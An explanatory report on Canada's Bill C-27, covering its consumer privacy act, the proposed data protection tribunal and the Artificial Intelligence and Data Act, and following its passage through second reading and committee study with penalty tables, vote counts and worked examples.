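# Bill C-27, Canada's Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022: what it contained and how it moved through Parliament

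## The privacy reform behind the bill and its two privacy acts, to June 2022

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian government bill that would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and enacted the country's first statute on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it on 16 June 2022 alongside the justice minister, David Lametti, as LaCasse reported in *Canada introduces new federal privacy and AI legislation* (2022). The House of Commons approved it in principle on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee, where it died on 6 January 2025 at prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session. A new privacy bill, *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), had its first reading on 15 June 2026. It leaves out AI regulation and the tribunal that C-27 would have created,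 according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

When a bill starts in the Commons, a minister introduces it at first reading, without debate. At second reading, members debate its principle and scope and vote on whether to send it to a committee. The committee studies the bill clause by clause and reports it back with or without amendments. At report stage, the whole House debates the committee's version and can amend it, and at third reading it debates and votes on the resulting bill. The Library of Parliament (2025) describes the process in the Senate, the upper house, as similar. Both Houses must approve the same text, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Legislative Process* guide, and the bill then becomes an Act only with royal assent.

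C-27 completed two of these stages. The *C-27* page in LEGISinfo, Parliament's record of bills, lists report stage and every later stage as "Not reached".

### Why the government wanted a new privacy law

Champagne wanted to replace the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA, which Parliament passed in 2000, four years before Facebook existed. Its core rules are in a schedule of "fair information principles" that do not read like ordinary statute. Its enforcement was weak. The Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer of Parliament who investigates complaints, could end an investigation only with findings and non-binding recommendations, and the next step was an application to the Federal Court. The largest fine for an offence was $100,000 (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, Library of Parliament, 2022), which a large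 technology company could easily absorb.

The law had drawn complaints for years. The Commons ethics committee recommended changes in its 2018 review of PIPEDA, and again in two reports on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data. Daniel Therrien, then Privacy Commissioner, asked for reform in successive annual reports. In the 2019–2020 report, he wrote that the law was "simply not up to protecting our rights in a digital environment".

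The government first responded with a statement of principles, the Digital Charter, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published in 2019 after consultations that began in June 2018. The charter, which is not a statute, lists ten principles, including control and consent, transparency and portability of data, and "strong enforcement and real accountability". C-27 took its short title from the charter, and putting the enforcement principle into law would have changed the most for companies.

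An expected European Union review also gave Canada a loose deadline for reform. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, companies can send personal data to a country outside the EU without extra guarantees, such as special contract terms, if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately. The Commission made that finding for PIPEDA in 2001 and reaffirmed it in 2006, both times under an older, less demanding directive. The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, left existing findings in place until the Commission reassessed them, which it was to do every four years. Charland and colleagues therefore expected the reassessment of Canada no later than 2022. PIPEDA, which dated from 2000, might not pass.

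Navdeep Bains, Champagne's predecessor as minister, made the first attempt when he tabled Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020. It contained earlier versions of the two privacy acts and nothing on AI. The House debated it on three days, the last of them 19 April 2021, but it never passed second reading, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020* page. The bill died in August 2021 when Parliament was dissolved for an election.

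Commissioner Therrien was also disappointed with C-11. He objected that its purpose clause put privacy and commercial interests on an equal footing, and he wanted commerce to operate within a framework of rights. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* presented the new bill as a response to feedback on the earlier proposal, but the purpose clause stayed essentially the same. C-27 did open with a preamble linking privacy to "individual autonomy and dignity", but Charland and colleagues pointed out that the preamble would not appear in the new privacy act itself.

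Some of the more technical changes also mattered. Under C-11, according to a comparison of the two bills by the law firm Fasken, disposing of someone's information meant deleting it permanently. C-27 let companies anonymize it instead, which meant altering it irreversibly so that nobody could identify the person by any means. The act did not apply to anonymized information. C-11 also required companies to ensure that their contractors gave personal information "substantially the same" protection as the law required of the companies themselves, and C-27 tightened this to equivalent protection.

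### Forty clauses, three acts

The bill Champagne tabled, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), has 40 clauses in four parts. Three of those clauses each contain an entire act with its own numbered sections.

Part 1 runs from clause 2 to clause 36. Clause 2 contains all 130 sections of the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA). The other clauses in the part remove the privacy rules from PIPEDA, rename what is left the Electronic Documents Act, and adjust other statutes to match. Part 2 has two clauses, and the first, clause 37, contains the 21 sections of the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act (the Tribunal Act). Part 3 is clause 39, which contains the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a law to regulate AI systems in interprovincial and international trade. Part 4 is clause 40, which covers when the bill would come into force.

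So a committee working "clause by clause" would meet almost the entire privacy reform in the second clause it opened.

### What the CPPA would have required

The CPPA applied to personal information that organizations collect, use or disclose in the course of commercial activity, and to information about employees of federally regulated businesses such as banks and telecommunications companies. Government institutions stayed under a separate law, the Privacy Act. If a province had a substantially similar law, the federal cabinet could exempt organizations from the CPPA for information they handled within that province.

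Whether or not it needed consent, an organization could handle personal information only if a reasonable person would find both its purposes and its methods appropriate. The relevant factors included how sensitive the information was, whether less intrusive means were available at a comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits.

Consent was the rule. To get valid consent, an organization had to explain in plain language:

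- why it wanted the information;
- how it would collect, use or disclose it;
- what consequences were reasonably foreseeable;
- which specific type of information it wanted;
- which third parties, or types of third parties, might receive it.

Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if a person could reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. The CPPA turned that test into a checklist, which is easier to comply with and enforce. Consent had to be express unless the context and the sensitivity of the information made implied consent appropriate. A company could not make its service conditional on consent to more than the service needed, and people could withdraw consent on reasonable notice.

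Sections 18 to 51 set out the exceptions. Most came from PIPEDA and cover things like emergencies, fraud, debt collection and police requests, but the new ones drew more attention.

Section 18 let an organization collect or use information without a person's knowledge or consent for listed business activities: providing a product or service the person had requested, securing its information and networks, and keeping its products safe. The cabinet could add to the list by regulation. The section also had a broader exception for any activity in which the organization had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the potential adverse effect on the individual. To rely on it, the organization first had to identify the likely harms, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and record its assessment, which the Commissioner could ask to see.

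Both exceptions applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and if its purpose was not to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. A shop could use a customer's address to deliver a parcel without consent, but it could not rely on section 18 to use her past orders for advertising. The section also did not allow disclosure to anyone else. But the organization made the first judgement about its own legitimate interest, and nobody outside it would see that assessment unless the Commissioner asked for it.

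Section 39 let an organization disclose information without consent for "socially beneficial purposes", meaning health, public amenities or infrastructure, environmental protection, and anything else the cabinet might add. The organization had to de-identify the information first and give it to an eligible recipient, such as a government institution, a hospital, a university or a public library. A mobile phone company, for example, could have given a health authority records of how people moved around a city during an epidemic. De-identifying, a weaker step than anonymizing, means that nobody can identify the person directly from the information, "though a risk of the individual being identified remains". The act prohibited organizations from using de-identified information to identify people, with some exceptions such as testing security.

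The CPPA also gave individuals several rights that PIPEDA either lacks or leaves implicit.

The bill would have let a person ask an organization in writing to dispose of their information if the organization had handled it unlawfully, if the person had withdrawn consent, or if the organization no longer needed it to keep providing a product or service. Unless it had handled the information unlawfully, the organization could refuse on any of six grounds, including a legal duty to keep the data, a request made in bad faith, or a deletion already scheduled under its retention policy. The retention-policy ground did not apply to a minor's information.

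The right to data mobility depended on later cabinet action. A person could ask one organization to send their information to another only if both were subject to a "data mobility framework", and these frameworks required cabinet regulations. The section creating the right also needed its own cabinet order to come into force.

The rules on automated decisions covered any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", which was broad enough to include simple scoring rules as well as neural networks. If an organization used such a system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a significant impact on someone, that person could ask for an explanation. The organization then had to identify the type of information it used, its source, and the reasons or principal factors behind the result. A rejected loan applicant could therefore learn why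 she was rejected, but Charland and colleagues noted that the act gave no explicit right to ask an employee to reverse the decision.

### One complaint, from start to finish

To see how the enforcement scheme works, suppose a customer of an online clothing shop withdraws her consent and asks the shop in writing to dispose of her purchase history, but the shop does nothing.

1. She files a written complaint with the Privacy Commissioner, who must investigate unless one of twelve grounds for declining applies (the complaint is trivial, say, or the shop has already given a fair response). The investigation could end in mediation or in a compliance agreement, under which the shop accepts terms set by the Commissioner.
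2. If the matter remains unresolved, the Commissioner may open an inquiry. This is a more formal stage, at which both the customer and the shop have a right to be heard. The Commissioner has one year from the complaint to finish it, and can extend that by up to another year.
3. The Commissioner issues a decision with findings and reasons, and can order the shop to comply with the act, which here means disposing of the data. This is the power that PIPEDA withholds.
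4. The Commissioner decides whether to recommend a financial penalty, taking into account the shop's precautions, its efforts to repair the damage and its record. The Commissioner cannot impose the penalty.
5. The file goes to the new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. It hears from the shop and the Commissioner, relies on the Commissioner's findings unless it has replaced them on appeal, and decides whether a penalty is appropriate and how large it should be. If the shop proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the contravention, there is no penalty.
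6. The Tribunal's decision is final except for judicial review, in which the federal courts examine whether the decision was lawful and do not simply decide the case again.

After the third or fourth step, either party could appeal the Commissioner's findings or order to the Tribunal within 30 days, and the customer could also appeal a decision *not* to recommend a penalty. On questions of law, the Tribunal would substitute its own view if the Commissioner was wrong. On questions of fact, it could intervene only for a "palpable and overriding error", meaning an obvious mistake that affects the outcome. If nobody appealed, or the appeal failed, the Commissioner's order could become enforceable as a Federal Court order.

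The customer could sue only at this point. The CPPA created a private right of action, a right to claim damages in court for a breach of the act, but she could use it only if the Commissioner had found against the shop with no appeal outstanding, the Tribunal had found against it, or it had been criminally convicted of a related offence. She then had two years to sue. A speaker at the Commons industry committee in May 2024, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, fairly described the Commissioner as "the court of first instance" and said that the scheme was not "an unfettered private right of action". It would have spared companies many speculative lawsuits, but an injured person would have had to wait, possibly for years, on a process that she did not control.

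The list of contraventions that could lead to a penalty included ignoring a disposal request, collecting information without valid consent and failing to protect it. The list omitted refusing to explain an automated decision and breaking the basic rule that purposes must be appropriate. For those two, the Commissioner could issue an order but could not recommend a penalty.

### The Tribunal

Under the Tribunal Act, the cabinet would have appointed three to six members to the new Tribunal on the minister's recommendation. At least three had to have experience in information and privacy law. Members would have served terms of up to five years and could have been reappointed, and the cabinet could have removed them only for cause. Hearings would normally have been public.

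The tribunal could only hear appeals from the Commissioner's findings, orders and decisions under the CPPA and impose penalties under the same act. It had no role under AIDA, and complainants and companies had to go through the Commissioner before they could go to it. The bill stalled in committee over whether Canada needed this extra layer.

### Penalties and prosecutions

The CPPA also made some serious misconduct an offence, to be tried in the criminal courts rather than by the Tribunal. An organization committed an offence if it knowingly broke certain rules, for example by hiding a data breach it had to report, re-identifying people from de-identified data, punishing a whistleblower, or defying an order of the Commissioner. Obstructing one of the Commissioner's investigations was also an offence. The Attorney General would decide whether to prosecute, and a court would set the fine.

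In the example, the shop commits no offence by ignoring the customer's request, but it does if the Commissioner orders it to dispose of her data and it knowingly refuses. An organization could not be punished twice for the same act, because the Tribunal could no longer impose a penalty once a prosecution had begun.

The Tribunal could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of an organization's gross global revenue in the previous financial year, whichever was higher. This maximum applied to all the contraventions in one recommendation taken together. An organization convicted on indictment, the more serious form of prosecution, could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of that revenue, whichever was higher.

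| Global revenue | Maximum Tribunal penalty | Maximum fine on indictment |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million (3% would be only $3 million) | $25 million (5% would be only $5 million) |
| $1 billion | $30 million (3%) | $50 million (5%) |

The maximum fine on summary conviction, the less serious form, was $20 million or 4%, whichever was higher. That comes to $20 million for the smaller firm and $40 million for the larger.

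The billion-dollar company's maximum fine would have been 500 times PIPEDA's $100,000. Philippe Dufresne, who succeeded Therrien as Privacy Commissioner in June 2022, later told the committee that the bill's maximums were comparable to European ones and in some instances higher, according to openparliament.ca.

The fixed dollar amounts also made the maximums higher, relative to revenue, for smaller firms. The percentage set the maximum only when revenue exceeded about $333 million for a Tribunal penalty or $500 million for a fine. If the clothing shop had revenue of $100 million, its maximum penalty would be 10% of annual revenue, compared with 3% for the billion-dollar company. The act required the Tribunal to consider an organization's ability to pay, so a small business would have been unlikely to face anything near the maximum, but that protection depended on the Tribunal's judgement.

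## The artificial intelligence act and second reading, June 2022 to April 2023

Bill C-11 had not included a separate act on AI, so the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was new even to people who had followed the privacy reform for years. AIDA was short, with 41 sections compared with the CPPA's 130, and it left much of its detail to regulations that the government would write after the bill passed. Many of the arguments over AIDA in the next ten months were about how much it left to those regulations.

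### Who and what AIDA covered

AIDA applied only to private-sector activities carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The law firm Dentons noted that the trade limit placed the act within federal jurisdiction. The act excluded government institutions and anything under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic spy agency. The cabinet could exempt other federal or provincial bodies by regulation.

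The act defined an AI system broadly. As quoted by the law firm AHBL, the definition covered any technology that processes data related to human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The technology could use genetic algorithms, neural networks, machine learning "or another technique".

AIDA covered both "harm" and "biased output". "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or economic loss. Damage to a community or institution counted only if particular people suffered it. "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that treated someone adversely, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to reduce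 a group's disadvantages.

### The duties, and a hiring tool

The main obligations were in sections 6 to 12, which Charland and colleagues set out in their summary of the bill:

- Section 6: anyone who used anonymized data in designing, developing or running AI systems had to establish measures for anonymizing and managing it.
- Section 7: the person responsible for a system had to assess whether it was a "high-impact system".
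- Section 8: if it was, they had to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output.
- Section 9: they had to monitor whether people were following those measures and whether the measures worked.
- Section 10: they had to keep general records of all this, including the reasons for their answer under section 7.
- Section 11: anyone who made a high-impact system available, or managed its operation, had to publish a plain-language description of its use, its output and the mitigation measures.
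- Section 12: if a high-impact system caused material harm, or was likely to, the person responsible had to notify the Minister as soon as feasible.

Suppose a software company in Montreal sells a tool that ranks job applicants to a retailer with shops across Canada. The tool learned from the hiring records of managers who preferred men, so it gives women lower scores. The tool is an AI system, the sale crosses provincial borders, and the lower scores are biased output unless the company can justify them.

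Sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 applied only to high-impact systems, defined as those that met criteria "established in regulations". No such regulations existed. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Green MP Elizabeth May quoted this definition to the House and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

The Montreal company therefore could not have learned from the act whether it had to check its product for bias. If the regulations covered hiring tools, the company would have to look for bias, reduce it, monitor the result and publish an account of what it had done. The retailer would also have to publish a description. If the regulations did not cover hiring tools, the company would need little more than a record of why it thought the tool was not high-impact. A rejected applicant could still go to a human rights commission under existing law, but only if she found out that the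 software had marked her down.

The regulations would also have defined "material harm", the trigger for notifying the Minister. AIDA would not have applied to a federal department that used the same tool on its own applicants.

### Enforcement by a minister

The cabinet would designate a minister to enforce the act. The Minister could order a company to hand over its records. If the Minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken any of its duties, the Minister could order an audit at the company's expense, and then order the company to fix any problems the audit found. If a high-impact system created "a serious risk of imminent harm", the Minister could order those responsible to stop using it or offering it. Any of these orders would become enforceable as a Federal Court order once it was filed there.

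The shutdown power would have been hard to use against the hiring tool. Biased output alone was not enough to trigger it, so the Minister would have had to argue that a lost job was an economic loss, that the loss was imminent and that the risk was serious.

AIDA also provided for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, who would have had none of the Privacy Commissioner's independence. The Minister could choose whether to designate a senior official as commissioner and which powers to delegate to that official. The Minister could delegate any power except the power to make regulations.

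The act allowed the cabinet to create a scheme of administrative penalties but set no amounts. It set maximum fines for two tiers of offences, which the criminal courts would try. For organizations, each maximum was the greater of a fixed sum and a share of gross global revenue.

| Offence | Organization, on indictment | Organization, on summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the Minister or an auditor | $10 million or 3% | $5 million or 2% | A fine set by the court on indictment; up to $50,000 on summary conviction |
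| The general offences in sections 38 and 39 | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% | A fine set by the court, up to five years less a day in prison, or both, on indictment; up to $100,000, two years less a day, or both, on summary conviction |

The act set out three general offences. The first was possessing or using personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. The second was making a system available, without lawful excuse, while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about whether it was, if the harm occurred. The third was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss occurred.

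These offences covered every AI system, whether or not it was high-impact. They were the most complete part of AIDA, because a prosecutor would not have needed the missing criteria for high-impact systems. But a company that carelessly sold a biased hiring tool would probably not have been guilty of any of them.

### The debate opens

The House debated the bill at second reading on 4 and 28 November 2022 and on 7 March, 28 March and 20 April 2023. It held the second reading vote on 24 April 2023.

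Champagne opened the second reading debate on 4 November 2022. According to the House of Commons' *Commons Debates* (2022), he argued that companies had to be accountable for their AI systems if people were to trust them. He said AIDA would immediately draw "clear, bright lines" around the most harmful conduct and let the regulations evolve with the technology. He supported the bill as a whole on the grounds that Canadians needed more control over their data, children needed better protection and businesses needed Canada to keep its adequacy status with the EU. He asked members more than once to send the bill to committee as a Christmas present to the nation's children, but they did not send it until late April 2023.

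The Conservatives, the official opposition, agreed that Canada needed a new privacy law but thought this one needed "massive rewrites". Ryan Williams, who gave their main reply, objected that the bill nowhere called privacy a fundamental right. He thought the "legitimate interest" exception let businesses decide for themselves whether it applied, and he estimated that a complaint could take three years to pass through the Commissioner, the Tribunal and the courts. He wanted a separate bill for AI, and complained that AIDA had no independent expert regulator and did not mention facial recognition, which the ethics committee had studied.

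Champagne replied to the point about rights by citing the preamble, which would not have been part of the new privacy act. Rachel Blaney of the New Democratic Party (NDP) asked whether a government could use its appointments to the Tribunal for political ends. Champagne answered that specialized tribunals were common and that the Tribunal's decisions could go to the Federal Court of Appeal. The Tribunal Act, however, allowed only judicial review, not appeals.

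The Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, promised to support the bill at second reading. In his summary of the first day, Michael Walsh, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reported that the party wanted more prescriptive rules, closer to the GDPR, and full respect for Quebec's own privacy legislation. The party also thought AIDA had too little connection to the other two acts to belong in the same bill. On 28 November, Bloc MP Marie-Hélène Gaudreau called C-27 "really two bills in one", according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #136*.

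Brian Masse, speaking for the NDP that day, worried mainly that the Tribunal would undermine the Privacy Commissioner. Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal, defended AIDA as a risk-based law that would work alongside the EU's planned AI rules and give smaller Canadian firms flexible ways to comply.

Mike Morrice, one of the two Green members, asked Champagne why the bill did not cover federal political parties. The minister said that he was always willing to listen.

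### One bill, two votes

The NDP had already tried to separate the AI act from the rest of the bill. On 22 November Peter Julian, its member for New Westminster—Burnaby, raised a point of order under Standing Order 69.1, which lets the Speaker order separate votes at second or third reading on parts of a bill that are not closely related. Julian argued that the two privacy acts belonged together, as they had in C-11, but that AIDA did not directly concern privacy.

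The Conservatives agreed, and their House leader pointed out that, apart from one definition, Part 3 did not refer to Parts 1 or 2. The government replied the next day that privacy linked all three parts, since AI systems put personal information at risk in ways that privacy law alone did not address. It argued that dividing the bill would keep members from considering those risks together.

The Speaker ruled on 28 November (full text on openparliament.ca). He accepted that the three acts shared a broad theme, the use and protection of personal information, but he did not think that was enough for a single vote. The only cross-reference he found between Part 3 and the rest of the bill was AIDA's use of the CPPA's definition of "personal information". He therefore ordered two votes, one on Parts 1 and 2 and the other on Part 3. If the House rejected either group, he would have the bill reprinted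 without the rejected parts before it went to committee.

This was a sensible reading of the bill, because the government's drafters had written AIDA so that it could stand almost entirely alone. The government still had a fair point that privacy and AI overlap in practice.

The Speaker's ruling divided the vote but not the bill itself. Even some members who welcomed the ruling seem to have missed this. In March, the NDP's Alexandre Boulerice told the House he was pleased that the bill was being split "so that we can study it in two parts", but the Speaker had said that the rule did not divide a bill for study. A later motion in the House proposed letting the committee divide C-27 into three bills, which would have been unnecessary if the ruling had already divided it.

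### The government fills in some blanks

When debate resumed on 7 March 2023, Matthew Green confirmed that the NDP would vote for the bill at second reading and then seek "a long list of amendments". He wanted AIDA to cover government institutions and wanted its commissioner to be an independent agent of Parliament (House of Commons, 2023). Boulerice added that people in Montreal's AI industry feared hasty rules that would not match those of Canada's trading partners. Julie Vignola of the Bloc asked for a guarantee that C-27 would not interfere with Quebec's recent privacy reform.

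Rick Perkins, a Conservative, objected that AIDA would make the minister "judge, jury and executioner", because the minister would define AI by regulation, enforce the regulations, investigate breaches and impose fines.

Six days later, on 13 March, Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, released a companion document explaining how it meant to use the act. AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* is an archived copy. The department listed factors that it would weigh in deciding what counted as high-impact, including the severity of possible harms, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and how well another law already covered the risk. It also gave four examples of systems that interested it:

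- systems that screen people for jobs or for services such as credit;
- biometric systems that identify people or infer things about them;
- systems that can influence behaviour on a large scale, such as those that recommend content online;
- systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars and medical triage.

The first example describes the Montreal company's product, and the department also cited a résumé-screening system that had discriminated against women. This strongly suggested that the company's product would count as high-impact, but there was still no rule. The department planned to consult on which systems should count as high-impact only after the bill received royal assent.

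The document was more useful on who would be responsible for what. In its worked example, a university researcher publishes a model, Firm A trains it on its own data and sells the resulting system, and Firm B uses that system. The researcher has no duties, because the publication is not commercial and a model alone is not a complete AI system. Firm A must test the system and document its limits. Firm B must check that its use respects those limits, monitor the system and publish a description. In the hiring example, the software company would be in Firm A's position and the retailer in Firm B's.

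The department also explained when a difference in treatment might be justified. A lender's system could consider income, which often correlates with race and gender, because it is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. However, the system could not use income as a stand-in for race or amplify the correlation.

The department expected the first regulations to take effect two years after royal assent, and so no earlier than 2025. It allowed six months for consultation, twelve to draft the regulations, three to consult on the draft and three more before they took effect. The first years after that would go mainly to education and voluntary compliance, and administrative penalties would come later.

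The document partly answered Perkins. The Public Prosecution Service would handle prosecutions without the Minister's involvement, and only a court could convict. But the same minister would still oversee the rules, investigate companies and issue orders, and administrative penalties, once they existed, would not need a court. The department argued that policy and enforcement had to stay closely linked in the early years because AI was changing quickly and enforcement decisions would shape policy.

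The privacy lawyer Barry Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. He was right about the largest of them, because the House was still being asked to approve the text tabled in June 2022, and nothing in the document bound the cabinet that would write the regulations.

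### An open letter from the AI industry

The House took up the bill again on 28 March. On 18 April, two days before the next scheduled debate, AI researchers and executives published an open letter urging members to "strongly and urgently support" AIDA. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, circulated the letter. It had 78 signatories when Hemmadi (2023) reported on it in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*, though IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* gives the number as 75.

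The best-known signatory was Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director and a pioneer of modern AI, who the previous month had signed an international letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Others included the chief executives of the technology companies AltaML, Canvass AI, D-Box Technologies and Kinova Robotics, and professors at the University of Alberta and the Université de Montréal.

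The signatories conceded that people could argue for improvements but called the bill "directionally sound". They wanted Parliament to adopt AIDA before the summer and warned of significant delays otherwise. They also thought being among the first countries with such a law would attract business to Canada.

The letter was partly solicited. Hemmadi obtained an email in which a Mila executive, asking for signatures, wrote that the minister "has solicited the support" of his AI advisory council for C-27. Bengio co-chaired that council, and Champagne had called it to an "emergency meeting" the previous Friday. The email also listed as signatories Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of National Bank and Cirque du Soleil, but none of them appeared on the published letter. A spokesperson for Mila said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organizers had decided to publish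 a shorter list drawn from the AI sector. There is no reason to doubt Bengio's publicly stated alarm about AI, but the letter is weak evidence of how Canadian researchers in general saw the bill.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sat on the same council and did not sign. She agreed that Canada urgently needed to regulate AI, but told IT World Canada that Parliament was "being asked to sign a blank cheque" because the bill left its substance to regulations. The government had argued that regulations would keep the law agile, and she replied that making regulations is not especially agile. She also disliked giving enforcement to the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry. She told Hemmadi that "it's not a race" to be first. Her colleague Michael Geist wanted the government to start again.

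### The votes of 24 April 2023

Debate ended on 20 April with the parties' positions largely unchanged. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, one opponent told the House that all three acts were flawed and called the Tribunal "duplicative, cumbersome and political". The House deferred the votes until after Question Period on Monday, 24 April.

LEGISinfo gives both votes the same description, but the House of Commons' *Journals No. 183* (2023) match each one to its parts and list how every member voted. By party, the results were:

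| Party | Parts 1 and 2 (privacy acts): yes | No | Part 3 (AIDA): yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 148 | 0 | 147 | 0 |
| Bloc Québécois | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| NDP | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conservative | 0 | 109 | 0 | 111 |
| **Total** | **205** | **109** | **203** | **112** |

Kevin Vuong, an independent from Toronto, was the only member to vote for the privacy acts and against AIDA. The other small differences between the totals came from members who took part in only one of the votes.

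The Bloc and the NDP had both wanted to deal with AI separately. If their 52 members had voted against Part 3, it would have lost by 164 to 151, and the Speaker would have sent the privacy acts to committee without it. Neither party had enough votes to do this alone. Both chose to let AIDA go to committee and to seek changes there.

With both questions carried, the House referred C-27, still a single bill, to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, known as INDU.

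## Committee study and the deadlock over the tribunal, September 2023 to September 2024

The committee's study of C-27 began with a dispute over amendments that the government had not finished drafting. Champagne appeared before INDU on 26 September 2023 and said he wanted to "put on the table specifically" how the government would improve the bill. He described eight amendments, three to the CPPA and five to AIDA, but did not provide the wording.

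Two days later the committee ordered him to produce it. On 3 October he replied with an overview and explained that his officials were still drafting with the Department of Justice. On 17 October Rick Perkins, the Conservative who had attacked the minister's powers at second reading, complained that dozens of witnesses were about to comment on clauses the government had already decided to change (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). He moved to summon the deputy minister, demand the draft texts and stop all meetings on the bill until they arrived.

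Ryan Turnbull, who usually spoke for the government side, tried to adjourn the debate and lost by 6 votes to 5. The four Conservatives, one Bloc member and one New Democrat on the committee could outvote the five Liberal votes when they all agreed. The committee then asked for the CPPA wording and agreed to wait for the AIDA wording until the hearings on that act began.

### The government's privacy amendments

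Champagne sent the CPPA drafts on 20 October. They covered three subjects (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023).

The first was the status of privacy. The government would add a line to the bill's preamble calling privacy a fundamental right and insert the word "fundamental" into the CPPA's purpose clause. Perkins had already objected that the clause would still balance the right against organizations' need to use personal information. Mark Schaan, a senior official in Champagne's department, told him that the needs of organizations could not come "at the expense of" the right. Perkins pointed out that the act would not contain those words. He had the stronger argument, because the draft changed only one side of the balance that Therrien had criticized in C-11.

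The second subject was minors. An organization deciding whether its purposes were appropriate would have to consider how sensitive the information was, "including by reason of being in relation to a minor". The drafts did not define "minor".

The third was compliance agreements. The Privacy Commissioner could now make one during a formal inquiry, and it could require the company to pay money. In the earlier example, the clothing shop could have settled and paid without the case reaching the Tribunal, but only if it agreed to the terms. The customer could still have sued if the settlement did not compensate her.

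### Seven classes of high-impact system

The AIDA wording followed on 28 November. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) attached a guide to the changes, the largest of which dealt with the missing definition of a high-impact system. A system would now count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination;
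2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, which services, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation or ranking of content on search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that Health Canada already regulates;
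6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about people in proceedings before them;
7. help for police and other peace officers in enforcing the law.

The Montreal company's hiring tool was in class 1, and the guide mentioned the ranking of applicants. The company would have had to assess the tool's likely effects and reduce the risk of bias before selling it. The retailer would have had to check that the company had done so, provide human oversight, and give users a way to report problems. The cabinet could still have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, but only after considering the severity of possible harms, the effects on human rights and whether another law already dealt with them.

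Classes 6 and 7 partly addressed the complaint that AIDA left out government. The act would cover a company that sold an AI system to a police force, though it still wouldn't cover the police force that used it.

Champagne also proposed duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which people can use in many fields and for purposes their developers did not foresee. Before first releasing one, a company would have to:

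- assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, reduce the risks and test whether its measures worked;
- build in features that allow human oversight;
- make its "best efforts" to let the public recognize text, images, audio and video as AI-generated;
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance.

A separate rule required any AI system, high-impact or not, to identify itself as AI if someone could reasonably mistake it for a human.

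The duties would begin only when a company made a system or model available, or put a system to use, in interprovincial or international trade. Companies would not have to prove compliance during research and development before that point. This brought AIDA closer to the EU's AI Act and made it clearer to developers when their duties began, but it also meant nobody could use the act to check a dangerous system still in the laboratory.

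The AI and Data Commissioner would take over the Minister's investigative powers, and could enter premises, copy data and test systems. But the Commissioner would still work inside Champagne's department, and the Minister would keep the power to order companies to fix problems.

The amendments improved the tabled bill, but it still depended on regulations. Nine paragraphs set out what a company had to do before releasing a general-purpose system, and eight of them referred to rules that the cabinet had not yet written.

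### The arguments over AIDA

Champagne's guide acknowledged several complaints. Some people saw a conflict of interest in the same minister promoting and regulating the AI industry, as Teresa Scassa had argued before second reading ended. Moving investigations to an official in the same department only partly addressed this concern. Businesses worried about overlapping rules and the cost of meeting different definitions in different countries. Developers did not want to be held responsible for what customers did with their systems, and the government responded with separate duties for model builders, system suppliers and system operators.

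Perkins made a more dramatic version of the developers' complaint, telling the committee that the bill could send an academic to jail for five years because a company later commercialized the academic's work. That was an exaggeration, since AIDA's most serious offences required knowledge, recklessness or an intent to defraud.

Consultation was also contentious. Samir Chhabra, an official in the department, cited more than 30 round tables with over 550 participants in 2018, but these preceded C-11, which had no AI act. He thought a more recent figure of about 300 meetings referred to AIDA. In his letter, Champagne thanked people for feedback received since June 2022, when the government had already tabled the text.

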